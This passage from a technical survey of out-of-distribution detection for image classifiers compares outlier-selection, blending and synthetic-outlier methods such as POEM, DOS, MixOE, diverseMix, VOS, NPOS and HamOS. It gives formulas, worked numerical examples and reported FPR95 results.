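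On CIFAR-100, ATOM did better when it skipped the very hardest outliers. Its FPR95 was 44.38% with $q = 0$, which skips nothing, and 26.91% with $q = 0.125$, which skips the hardest eighth of the list. Skipping three quarters of the list gave 38.56%. Chen and colleagues explain that Tiny Images contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images. The network correctly classifies these as in-distribution, so they rank as the hardest outliers. With ImageNet-RC, which has far fewer near-duplicates, $q = 0$ worked best.

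### Posterior sampling

NTOM relies on a single estimate of the boundary between ID images and outliers. If that estimate is wrong, the method may keep choosing outliers from the wrong region. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) instead keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries and samples a new boundary each epoch, which is called Thompson sampling or posterior sampling.

A boundary here is a vector of weights $w$ applied to an image's feature vector $\phi(x)$. The product $w^\top\phi(x)$ is positive for images that look like outliers, negative for images that look ID and zero on the boundary itself. Each outlier gets the boundary score

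$$G(x) = -\,\lvert w^\top \phi(x) \rvert$$

which is highest for images close to the boundary. A product of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% probability of being an outlier and a score of −0.2. A product of 3 corresponds to 95% and a score of −3, so the method would choose the first image before the second.

In each epoch, POEM draws one $w$, scores 400,000 outliers and trains the network on the 50,000 with the highest scores, using the energy loss. It then updates the distribution by Bayesian linear regression on recent feature vectors, with a target of 3 for outliers and −3 for ID images. If the columns of $\Phi$ are those feature vectors and $y$ contains their targets, the new distribution is

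$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sigma^{-2}\Sigma_p^{-1}\Phi y,\; \Sigma_p^{-1}\big), \qquad \Sigma_p = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Sigma^{-1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the targets and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $w$ before any data. In directions of feature space with many examples, the distribution becomes narrow and the drawn boundaries hardly vary. In directions with few examples they vary more, which leads the method to try outliers that a single best estimate would pass over.

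Ming and colleagues drew outliers from ImageNet-RC and found that selecting them with POEM instead of at random lowered FPR95 from 19.25% to 15.14% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.62% to 2.54% on CIFAR-10. Both methods used the energy loss, so the gain comes from the selection. Tripling the number of random outliers on CIFAR-100 lowered FPR95 only to 19.19%. POEM took about twice as long to train (10.3 hours versus 5.0).

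### One outlier from each cluster

Jiang and colleagues argue that hard outliers can be too similar to one another. When they sorted TI-300K into six clusters, mining took nearly twice as many outliers from one cluster as from another. Their method, Diverse Outlier Sampling (DOS), selects outliers that are both hard and varied.

At each training step, DOS takes a group of candidate outliers and scales their feature vectors to length 1. Without this scaling, images with long feature vectors, usually those the network is confident about, would dominate the clustering. The K-means algorithm then divides the candidates into one cluster for each place in the batch, 64 in these experiments, by minimizing the squared distance between each vector and the center of its cluster. From each cluster, DOS picks the outlier with the lowest predicted probability of belonging to the extra class. The clustering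 takes about 12% of the training time.

Jiang and colleagues compared the selection methods on CIFAR-100. All methods in a column use the same architecture and loss. The figures are average FPR95 over six test sets.

| Selection | TI-300K, extra class | TI-300K, energy loss | ImageNet-RC, extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.9% | 37.7% | 7.6% |
| Hardest (NTOM) | 50.2% | 84.7% | 8.0% |
| Posterior sampling (POEM) | – | 55.7% | – |
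| One per cluster (DOS) | 24.4% | 29.4% | 3.2% |

DOS was best in every column, while NTOM did worse than random selection in all three. POEM did worse than random selection with TI-300K but better with ImageNet-RC and the energy loss (6.9% against 9.4%). Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak TI-300K results to the smaller pool. POEM's accuracy on ID images with TI-300K was also only 63.4%, against 68.7% for random outliers with the same loss, so its chosen outliers may have been too close to the training classes.

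Absolute FPR95 values differ surprisingly between laboratories. Ming and colleagues got 15.1% for POEM on CIFAR-100, while Jiang and colleagues got 6.9% with the same type of network, outlier pool and six test datasets. That gap is larger than the gain from POEM in either paper, so other groups need to confirm the advantage of DOS. The advantage did, however, also hold on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where FPR95 was 20.7% for DOS, 28.5% for random selection and 52.6% for NTOM. Another method, diverseMix, gets variety by blending outliers with one another.

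### ID images hidden among the outliers

The near-duplicates in Tiny Images are an example of contamination. If an unlabelled truck is among the outliers, the network is trained both to classify trucks as trucks and to make uncertain predictions about them.

Mining makes it worse when a pool of outliers contains in-distribution (ID) images. Suppose 5% of a pool of 400,000 images, or 20,000, are ID. A random selection of 100,000 would include about 5,000 of them, but selecting the 100,000 that look most like ID images could include all 20,000.

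Even without mining, hidden ID images have a disproportionate influence. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, point out that the OE loss is largest when the network is most confident, and a trained network is usually most confident on ID images. They reduce the influence of these images by replacing $-\log p$ in the loss with the first $t$ terms of its Taylor series around $p = 1$:

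$$L_{\text{Taylor}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{t}\frac{(1-p_k)^n}{n}$$

(The denominator in their paper is $n!$, but that series does not converge to $-\log p$.) The logarithm grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, while the truncated series stays bounded.

Suppose a ten-class network with $t = 30$ gives a truck image hidden among the outliers a probability of 99.1% for "truck" and 0.1% for each other class. The gradient on the "truck" logit is $0.991 - 0.1 = 0.891$ under the OE loss but only about 0.025 under the truncated loss, so the image has almost no effect. A real outlier with probabilities of 55% for one class and 5% for each of the others keeps most of its effect, with a gradient of 0.45 under OE and about 0.34 under the truncated loss. The method needs no labels to tell the two apart, but it also weakens the effect of real outliers on which the network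 is extremely confident, where its predictions most need correcting.

Fukuda and Aizawa deliberately mixed ID images into the outliers and measured average FPR95 on six test sets. Without outliers, the average was 33.35% on CIFAR-10 and 74.67% on CIFAR-100.

| Share of ID images among the outliers | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, Taylor | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.31% | 4.28% | 50.14% | 41.48% |
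| 10% | 4.57% | 4.46% | 50.54% | 42.08% |
| 50% | 6.63% | 5.22% | 57.78% | 42.83% |
| 95% | 28.06% | 11.38% | 82.28% | 61.29% |

Contamination of 10% hardly hurt OE, so a few in-distribution images, such as trucks, in a web collection are not a serious problem when the outliers are random. At 95%, OE on CIFAR-100 was worse than using no outliers. The truncated loss helped a lot at 95%, but on CIFAR-100 it was also almost 9 points better with clean outliers. That part of its advantage must have another cause, perhaps that it penalizes confident predictions less. The best $t$ was 20 or 30 on CIFAR-10 and 300, the highest value tried, on CIFAR-100.

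### Unlabelled images from deployment

A deployed classifier receives a steady supply of images, some of them OOD. The OOD images count as external outliers because they come from outside the training set, and they share the environment where the classifier has to work. But most of the images it receives may be ID, and nobody has labelled them.

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, treat such data as a mixture

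$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

where $\pi$ is the unknown share of OOD images. Their method, WOODS, trains the detector to accept as few of the deployment images as possible under two constraints. It may flag at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled ID images, and its classification error must stay below a limit.

Suppose the deployment data contain 9,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, and $\alpha$ is 5%. If the constraint also holds for the unlabelled ID images, the detector must accept at least 8,550 of them. Once it has rejected the other 450, it can only accept fewer images by flagging OOD ones, even though they aren't labelled as OOD. In practice, WOODS replaces the counts with smooth losses and adds penalties that grow when the network violates a constraint.

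This reasoning depends on several assumptions. The ID images from deployment must have the same distribution as the labelled training images, or the constraint does not protect them. Some of the deployment images must be OOD, and the error bound that Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove grows in proportion to $1/\pi$, so rare OOD inputs require much more data. The bound also covers only OOD images from the same distribution as those in the deployment data. Katz-Samuels and colleagues report an FPR95 on CIFAR-100 7.36 points lower than OE's. But when the later OOD images come from the same distribution as the collected ones, WOODS has in effect trained on unlabelled examples from its test distribution, which ordinary outlier exposure avoids.

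The assumption about ID images is the easiest to violate. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, give the example of a network that learned to recognize cars in sunny weather and then sees cars in snow. WOODS tends to push the snowy cars towards the OOD side, since they are in the deployment data but unlike the labelled images. Their method, SCONE, adds these images to the mixture as a separate component:

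$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{semantic}}$$

Nobody has to label the components. SCONE keeps the WOODS objective but requires nearly all ID images to have an energy below a negative margin $\eta$, rather than below 0 as in WOODS. This stricter constraint also lowers the energy of images close to the ID images in feature space, including the snowy cars if they are close enough. The theory assumes that every shifted image lies within a fixed distance of an ID image of the same class. Bai and colleagues also assume that the deployment data contain the true distributions of both the shifted images and the OOD images the network will encounter in testing.

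On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SCONE reached 84.69% accuracy, compared with 52.76% for WOODS. On corrupted handwritten digits, with clothing as the OOD images, accuracy rose from 88.10% to 96.51% and detection improved slightly. SCONE addresses the main drawback of outlier exposure described earlier, the loss of accuracy under covariate shift, but only for shifts that already appear in the deployment data.

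Deployment data could be especially useful against spurious features. A camera that photographs waterbirds at a lake will also photograph the lake without birds, perhaps with boats on it. A web collection would include such images only by chance.

### A test on apple leaves

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) compared several of these methods on a practical task, recognizing diseases in photographs of apple leaves. The dataset has 15,675 images, 8,527 of them for training, in five classes (four diseases and healthy leaves). The outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects that ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel. Shah started from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and tested it on cars, textures and flowers. The accuracy column gives the average over the five classes.

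| Method | Accuracy | FPR95, cars | FPR95, textures | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 93.4% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| No outliers, separate yes/no outputs | 94.2% | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| OE | 93.6% | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy-based training | 92.3% | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| WOODS | 91.6% | 85.8% | 59.7% | 84.7% |
| Extra class | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

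OE greatly improved detection of cars and textures without reducing accuracy, but it was less successful on flowers. Its FPR95 on flowers was higher than that of a network trained without outliers that had a separate yes/no output for each disease, although OE's AUROC was better (82.6% against 79.4%). Energy-based training beat OE on all three test sets.

Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound rather than a competitor because it requires labelled outliers. But OE and energy-based training used the same 1,600 images and also required knowing that they were outliers. The extra class's near-perfect result therefore deserves more attention than Shah gives it, particularly as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had found an extra class less effective than the uniform target. The training procedure may explain some of the difference, because Shah trained the extra-class network from the ImageNet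 weights but gently fine-tuned a finished leaf classifier for OE. The task may also suit an extra class, since all the training images are close-ups of apple leaves and almost any other photograph looks different.

The WOODS result is weak evidence of how the method would perform with real deployment data. Shah simulated this data by mixing 1,505 unused leaf images with the same ImageNet-O outliers, so WOODS had to work with missing labels and didn't benefit from orchard images. It was also difficult to train. With the initial settings, one penalty grew until validation accuracy fell by 20%, and Shah had to cap the penalty. OE did not converge reliably when trained from scratch on a dataset of this size, and combining a high learning rate with a heavy weight on the outliers led to low-confidence predictions on apple leaves too.

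Shah ran only small hyperparameter searches on a single Apple M2 processor, so better tuning could change the ranking of the methods. The OOD images were also fairly easy for a person to tell from leaves. An orchard would need a detector that also flags apple leaves with an unfamiliar disease, but none of the three test sets contained such leaves.

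## Blending and extending external outliers

Choosing outliers carefully doesn't help if the collection contains nothing close to the training images, so researchers have tried altering the outliers. MixOE blends them with training images, diverseMix blends them with one another, and DivOE changes their pixels so that the network is more likely to mistake them for in-distribution images.

The blending methods borrow from techniques for training ordinary classifiers. The paper *mixup* (2017) proposed blending two training images pixel by pixel and blending their labels in the same proportion:

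$$\tilde{x} = m\,x_i + (1-m)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = m\,y_i + (1-m)\,y_j$$

Here each label is a list of probabilities, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first of three classes. The proportion $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, all proportions are equally likely, and larger values of $\alpha$ make even blends more likely. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, nearly every blend consists of a single image, and mixup becomes ordinary training.

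*CutMix* (2019) introduced a variant that pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and blends the labels by area. If a patch of truck covers 30% of a picture of a cat, the label is 70% cat and 30% truck. The method raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, by 2.28 points.

### MixOE: blending training images with outliers

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) designed MixOE for fine-grained OOD inputs. When they projected a network's feature vectors onto a plane, outliers from the web surrounded the conventional OOD images. The fine-grained OOD images were spread much more widely, and many lay near or among the ID images, where there were few outliers. Blends of ID images and outliers could cover that region.

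For each blend, MixOE takes an ID image with label $y_{\text{in}}$ and an external outlier, draws a proportion $m$, and combines the two with either mixup or CutMix. The target is the same blend of the true label and the uniform distribution $u$:

$$\tilde{y} = m\,y_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,u$$

The full loss is the cross-entropy on ordinary ID images plus a constant times the cross-entropy on the blends. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss on a blend splits into two parts,

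$$L(\tilde{x}) = -m \log p_y(\tilde{x}) + (1-m)\,L_{\text{OE}}(\tilde{x})$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the ID image's true class. At $m = 0$ this is the OE loss on a pure outlier, and at $m = 1$ it is the ordinary classification loss. In between, the target confidence falls in a straight line from 100% to $1/K$. With 90 classes, an even blend has a target of 50.6% for the true class.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, covering aircraft, cars, butterflies and North American birds. They trained on 90 to 200 classes from each dataset and held out between 10 and 55 others as fine-grained OOD data, with three random splits per dataset. Images from the other three datasets served as conventional OOD data. They argue that a fine-grained test makes sense only if the training classes are narrow. A network trained to recognize cats in general might reasonably classify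 a leopard as a cat, but a classifier of bird species should not label an unseen species as one from its training set.

The outliers came from WebVision, a collection of images found by searching the web for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 491,000 images related to the four test subjects, leaving about 1.9 million. They then fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 for ten epochs. The table shows FPR95, calculated from their detection rates and averaged over the three splits.

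| Training set | OOD images | No outliers (MSP) | OE | MixOE with mixup | MixOE with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Held-out classes | 78.6% | 79.9% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Aircraft | Other datasets | 28.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| Cars | Held-out classes | 43.9% | 47.5% | 37.0% | 31.1% |
| Cars | Other datasets | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Butterflies | Held-out classes | 67.2% | 69.0% | 61.5% | 59.8% |
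| Butterflies | Other datasets | 11.5% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Birds | Held-out classes | 77.6% | 78.6% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Birds | Other datasets | 31.3% | 2.0% | 13.7% | 8.1% |

OE greatly improved the detection of conventional OOD images but made fine-grained detection slightly worse on all four datasets. MixOE improved fine-grained detection by 4 to 13 points but missed most of the unfamiliar aircraft, butterflies and birds. On the bird dataset, it was clearly worse than OE at detecting images from the other datasets.

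MixOE raised classification accuracy by about one point on average, while OE lowered it by 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blends made mostly from an ID image act as extra training data, which would help because these datasets often have only tens of images per class.

The outliers account for only part of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues blended ID images with one another and used no outliers, fine-grained FPR95 fell by 2.7 points with mixup and 4.3 with CutMix, averaged over the four datasets. With MixOE, it fell by 5.8 and 8.1 points. But blending ID images with CutMix made conventional detection worse on every dataset. A blend of two class labels always gives at least one class 50% or more, so it never trains the network to assign equal probability to every class.

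### A waterbird blended with a car

MixOE was not designed for spurious features, but how it would treat them can be inferred from its training targets. The following analysis is not a finding of Zhang and colleagues.

Suppose a network has the classes "waterbird" and "landbird", and every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird on land. MixOE uses mixup to blend a waterbird half and half with a car photographed indoors. The target is

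$$0.5 \times (1, 0) + 0.5 \times (0.5, 0.5) = (0.75, 0.25)$$

In the blend, the bird and the water are both at half strength. Changing the proportion changes both equally, so no blend shows water without a bird.

A network that uses only the background can therefore meet all of these targets. Let $w$ be the strength of the water in the image and $l$ the strength of the land, and let the network give "waterbird" the probability $0.5 + 0.5(w - l)$. That is 100% for a waterbird on water, 75% for the half blend and 50% for the car alone. The same network also gives "waterbird" a probability of 100% for an empty lake. A network that used only the bird would have the same training loss, so MixOE does not favor it over the shortcut. Some training images in the Waterbirds benchmark show waterbirds on land, and these penalize the shortcut, but ordinary training includes them too.

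CutMix can separate the bird from the water, but the resulting label is unhelpful. If a patch from a car image covers a quarter of the image and hides the bird, the result shows only water and part of a car. Its target is still $0.75 + 0.25/2 = 87.5\%$ for "waterbird", which encourages the network to rely on the water. A later section covers MixOE's scores on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of faces.

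### diverseMix: blending outliers with one another

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, start from the earlier finding that outliers need variety and try to explain it. They prove an upper bound on a detector's error at test time. Most of its terms depend on how well training went, how flexible the network is and how much data there is. The term that depends on the choice of outliers is

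$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}} \epsilon(h, h^*)$$

where $\mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}$ is the set of detectors that do as well as possible on the ID images and the training outliers, $h^*$ is an ideal detector for all OOD inputs, and $\epsilon$ is how often the two disagree on test inputs. The term thus describes the worst detector that the training data cannot rule out.

If all the outliers are indoor photographs, as in the earlier example, $\mathcal{H}_{\text{aux}}$ includes a detector that accepts every photograph of an empty lake. Adding photographs of lakes to the outliers removes that detector from the set. The worst detector that remains cannot be worse than the worst one before, so the bound falls or stays the same.

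Yao and colleagues argue that blending outliers has the same effect as collecting new ones. They assume that an even enough blend of two classes belongs to neither, so such a blend of a dog and a chair counts as a new class.

The argument is valid given its assumptions but does not show that blending helps much. It compares upper bounds on the errors rather than the errors themselves, and the bounds can be equal. It would also apply to a new class of pure noise, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found to be of little use. "Diversity" here means the range of object classes, so the theory does not specify which backgrounds the outliers need.

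The method, diverseMix, adjusts mixup so that the harder of two outliers contributes more. If $S_i$ and $S_j$ are their current detection scores, where a high score means "probably ID", the method computes

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{e^{S_i/T}}{e^{S_i/T} + e^{S_j/T}}, \qquad m \sim \text{Beta}(\hat{s}_i\alpha,\; \hat{s}_j\alpha)$$

and uses $m$ as the share of the first image. In the CIFAR experiments, $\alpha$ was 4 and the temperature $T$ was 10. If the two scores are 12 and 2, then $\hat{s}_i \approx 0.73$, so the first image makes up 73% of the blend on average. The network then trains on the blend as an outlier, with the energy loss, the uniform target or an extra class.

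Yao and colleagues used ImageNet-RC as the outliers and the energy loss. FPR95 was 1.92% on CIFAR-10 and 8.51% on CIFAR-100, lower than the figures they give for POEM. Since POEM's results differ so much between laboratories, the comparison within Yao and colleagues' own experiments is more informative:

| Treatment of the outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.43% | 16.30% |
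| mixup | 4.00% | 12.56% |
| diverseMix | 1.92% | 8.51% |

Both the blending and the adjusted proportions seem to matter. At a temperature of 1, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 15.62%, almost as high as with unchanged outliers. At that temperature, even a modest difference in scores makes the blend almost entirely the harder image, so the method is probably close to outlier mining.

It is less clear whether blending helps by creating new classes. Yao and colleagues also tried random colour changes, which keep an outlier's class the same. In one table these raised FPR95 on CIFAR-100 to 24.36%, as the theory would suggest, but a table in the appendix gives 14.47%, which is better than the result with unchanged outliers. The two tables also give different figures for CutMix (15.95% and 17.07%), though neither shows a large benefit from it.

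On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with the other 800 classes as outliers, diverseMix lowered FPR95 on far-OOD images from OE's 54.95% to 48.58%. On near-OOD images it was slightly worse than OE (59.81% against 59.12%). Yao and colleagues speculate that the blends resemble far-OOD images more than near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-100, diverseMix adds about 10% to the training time of the energy loss.

### DivOE: moving outliers towards the training data

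Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, create harder outliers by optimization. Their method, DivOE, changes the pixels of an outlier in the direction that raises the OE loss, and with it the network's confidence:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + a\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{OE}}(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

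Here $a$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ limits the total change in each pixel to $\epsilon$. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, with $a = 0.02$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$. A pixel that starts at 0.40 and rises at every step becomes 0.42 and then 0.44. The third step would take it to 0.46, but the limit caps it at 0.45. After five steps, the network trains on the altered image with the uniform target. ATOM alters half of its outliers in a similar way, mainly to resist deliberate attacks, while DivOE is meant to improve detection of ordinary OOD images.

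Zhu and colleagues altered half of the outliers in each batch, which lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from OE's 27.67% to 24.80%. Altering only a tenth lowered it slightly further, to 23.54%, but altering every outlier raised it to 43.18%. The increase was largest on cropped photographs of scenes, where FPR95 rose from about 5% to 61%. This suggests that the network still needs unaltered outliers to recognize the easy cases.

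Replacing the optimized changes with random noise gave an FPR95 of 26.16%, which achieved about half of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, DivOE lowered FPR95 from 13.76% to 11.66%, and random noise achieved about a quarter of that reduction. The gains were also uneven across test sets. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 54.11% to 34.16% for textures but rose from 4.58% to 12.97% for cropped scenes. Textures may have benefited most because the altered pixels themselves resemble fine textures.

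The two later papers compare their methods with OE and MixOE. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, whereas Yao and colleagues trained theirs for 100 epochs and took some baseline results from earlier work. All figures are FPR95.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues | ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Yao and colleagues |
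|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 13.76% | 27.67% | 61.94% | 9.66% | 19.54% |
| MixOE | 13.57% | 35.26% | 70.12% | 14.54% | 27.71% |
| DivOE | 11.66% | 24.80% | 60.12% | 11.41% | 18.91% |
| diverseMix | – | – | – | 1.92% | 8.51% |

MixOE did worse than OE in four of the five comparisons. These test sets are mostly conventional OOD data, and MixOE trains on few pure outliers because nearly all of its blends contain part of an ID image. DivOE's advantage over OE is small and does not hold on CIFAR-10 in Yao and colleagues' comparison.

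### What the starting outliers must contain

MixOE depends least on how close the outliers are to the training data, because its blends fall between the two. It assumes that unfamiliar objects also lie in that range. DivOE can change each pixel only slightly, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if the outliers are too far from the ID images. diverseMix needs outliers from several classes, because blending two images of the same class, such as chairs, produces little that is new.

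These methods cannot reliably supply a background that is missing from the outliers. If no outlier shows a lake, blending outliers with diverseMix will not produce one. MixOE also blends in ID images, some of which show lakes, but mixup always blends in the bird along with the lake. DivOE may be an exception, because it alters outliers to raise the network's confidence, using whatever features the network relies on. If those include water, the altered pixels might activate the same features, and training would then make the network less confident about them. But an outlier image of a car would still look like a car after these slight changes, and it is unknown whether the effect would carry over to photographs of real lakes.

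If the outliers include some empty lakes, however, MixOE can blend a waterbird on water half and half with an empty lake. The water stays at full strength while the bird fades, and the target for "waterbird" is still 75%. A network that relied only on the water and predicted 99% would have a loss of 1.16 on this blend, about twice the minimum of 0.56. The blend therefore penalizes the shortcut, but only because the collection already contained the lake.

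## Outliers sampled from a learned model

A trained network maps the images of each class to a particular region of feature space. Several methods sample feature vectors from just outside these regions, or from the gaps between them, and use them as outliers without collecting outlier images. Other methods use a generative model to turn such vectors into images, or to insert unfamiliar objects into real photographs.

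### VOS: the edge of a Gaussian

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS* (short for virtual outlier synthesis), assume that the feature vectors of each class follow a normal distribution. Class $k$ has its own mean $\mu_k$, and all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The estimates from $N$ training vectors $h_i$, of which $N_k$ belong to class $k$, are

$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i=k} (h_i-\hat\mu_k)(h_i-\hat\mu_k)^\top$$

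VOS stores 1,000 recent vectors per class and updates the estimates during training. An outlier for class $k$ is a draw $v$ from this distribution whose density is below a small threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}\,|\hat\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(v-\hat\mu_k)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(v-\hat\mu_k)\Big) < \epsilon$$

where $m$ is the length of the feature vector. In practice, VOS draws 10,000 vectors per class and keeps the least likely one.

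Suppose the feature vector is a single number, class A has a mean of 0, class B has a mean of 10, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The least likely of 10,000 draws from a class is typically about 4 standard deviations from the mean, so class A's outlier will be near −4 or 4, and class B's will be near 6 or 14. The class's density at these points is about 0.0001, compared with 0.40 at its mean.

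The training loss separates the outliers from the ID vectors by their energy $E$, the quantity behind the energy score:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a small network trained along with the classifier. The loss is low when $\phi$ gives a large value for outliers and a very negative one for ID images, and the detector uses the output of $\phi$ as its score. Unlike the energy loss of Liu and colleagues, this loss has no margins to tune.

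To continue the example, let the logits be $5-h$ for class A and $h-5$ for class B, and let $\phi$ leave the energy unchanged at first. An ID image at 0 has an energy of −5.0 and a loss of 0.007. The outlier at 4 has an energy of −1.1 and a loss of 1.4. The outlier at −4 has an energy of −9.0 and a loss of 9.0, because class A's logit keeps growing as $h$ moves away from class B.

Changing the final layer cannot fix this, because the energy score is a convex function of the feature vector. For any two outliers at opposite points around a class mean, at least one scores as high as the mean or higher. The correction has to come from $\phi$, which can learn to accept energies around −5 and reject both −9 and −1.1. Du and colleagues do not discuss this property, but it suggests that $\phi$ does more than remove the need for margins.

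VOS was applied mainly to object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and labels it. The network was trained on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds of object, and tested on unfamiliar objects from MS-COCO. Compared with the energy score, VOS lowered FPR95 from 56.89% to 47.53% and raised AUROC from 83.69% to 88.70%. Training with real outliers and the uniform target gave a slightly higher AUROC, 90.18%.

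The gap between synthetic and real outliers was much wider for image classification. On CIFAR-10, VOS lowered a WideResNet's FPR95 from 33.01% to 24.87% and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 points. In Liu and colleagues' earlier tests, real outliers lowered FPR95 from the same baseline to less than 9%.

Du and colleagues also replaced their outliers with simpler ones in the object-detection test. Adding Gaussian noise to ID feature vectors gave an AUROC of 68.02%, while using pure Gaussian noise as feature vectors gave 85.98%, achieving nearly half of VOS's gain over the energy score. The position of the outliers seems to matter, although a good part of the benefit comes from having any outliers to reject. Putting the VOS outliers into an extra class raised FPR95 to 65.25%, which is worse than using no outliers.

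### NPOS: sampling around boundary points

Real feature vectors may not form neat Gaussian clouds. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS), find the edge of the data from distances instead. They scale all feature vectors to length 1 and compute each vector's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors:

$$d_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

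NPOS treats the vectors with the largest distances as boundary points. It draws several candidates around each one from a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, then keeps the candidate with the largest $d_k$.

In a one-dimensional example with $k=2$ that ignores the scaling, the five training vectors are at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.0. The vector at 2.0 is the boundary point because its second-nearest neighbour is 0.8 away, while every other vector's is at most 0.2 away. If the candidates around it are 1.7, 2.1 and 2.4, the distances to their second-nearest training vectors are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1, so NPOS keeps 2.4, which has the largest distance.

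The filter's results depend on the quality of the candidates. *OVOR* (2024), a method for classifiers that learn new classes over time, uses NPOS but warns that some of the resulting "outliers" lie among the training samples.

NPOS also changes the classification loss so that each class's feature vectors cluster tightly around a prototype. Tao and colleagues tested both changes by fine-tuning CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows average FPR95 on four OOD test sets.

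| Outliers | Ordinary classification loss | Loss that tightens the classes |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 19.16% | 15.08% |
| NPOS | 17.94% | 5.76% |

Switching to NPOS outliers adds about one point with the ordinary loss but more than nine with the new one. Nearest-neighbour distances probably identify the edge of a class much better when the class is compact.

NPOS had a smaller advantage over VOS on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its FPR95 was 37.93%, compared with 41.32% for VOS trained with the same classification loss, and it did worse than VOS on both sets of scene photographs.

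### Sampling between the classes

VOS checks only whether an outlier is unlikely for its own class. If class B in the earlier example had a mean of 4 instead of 10, one of class A's outliers would land in the middle of class B. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) points to this problem and argues that NPOS outliers are too close to one another.

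Their method, HamOS, explores the space between classes step by step. It places feature vectors on a sphere and starts at the midpoint between two neighbouring classes $u$ and $v$. It then favours points that are far from both, as measured by

$$P(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_k(z; u) + d_k(z; v)\big)$$

where each distance is to the $k$-th nearest member of that class. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current point like a ball that gets a random push and rolls across a landscape of height $-\log P(z)$. The ball tends to roll towards larger values of $P$, and its momentum carries it a long way between samples, so successive outliers differ more than they would after small random steps. HamOS rejects a new point if it looks much more like ID data than the starting midpoint did. It keeps the points along the whole path, which gives a mixture of easy and hard outliers.

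Li and Zhang print the outlier loss as the uniform-target loss with the opposite sign. Taken literally, this formula would reward confident predictions on outliers, so it may be a misprint. At test time, their detector uses nearest-neighbour distance rather than softmax probabilities.

HamOS reached an FPR95 of 10.48% on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.39% for NPOS. Li and Zhang report this 3.9-point difference as a 27.17% improvement, measured relative to NPOS's rate. On CIFAR-100, HamOS reached 46.68% and NPOS 51.41%. HamOS also trains with the loss from CIDER, a method that tightens classes without using outliers. CIDER alone reached 16.28% on CIFAR-10 and 49.64% on CIFAR-100, so the outliers account for roughly six and three points, respectively. On ImageNet, HamOS improved on both CIDER and VOS by less than two points.

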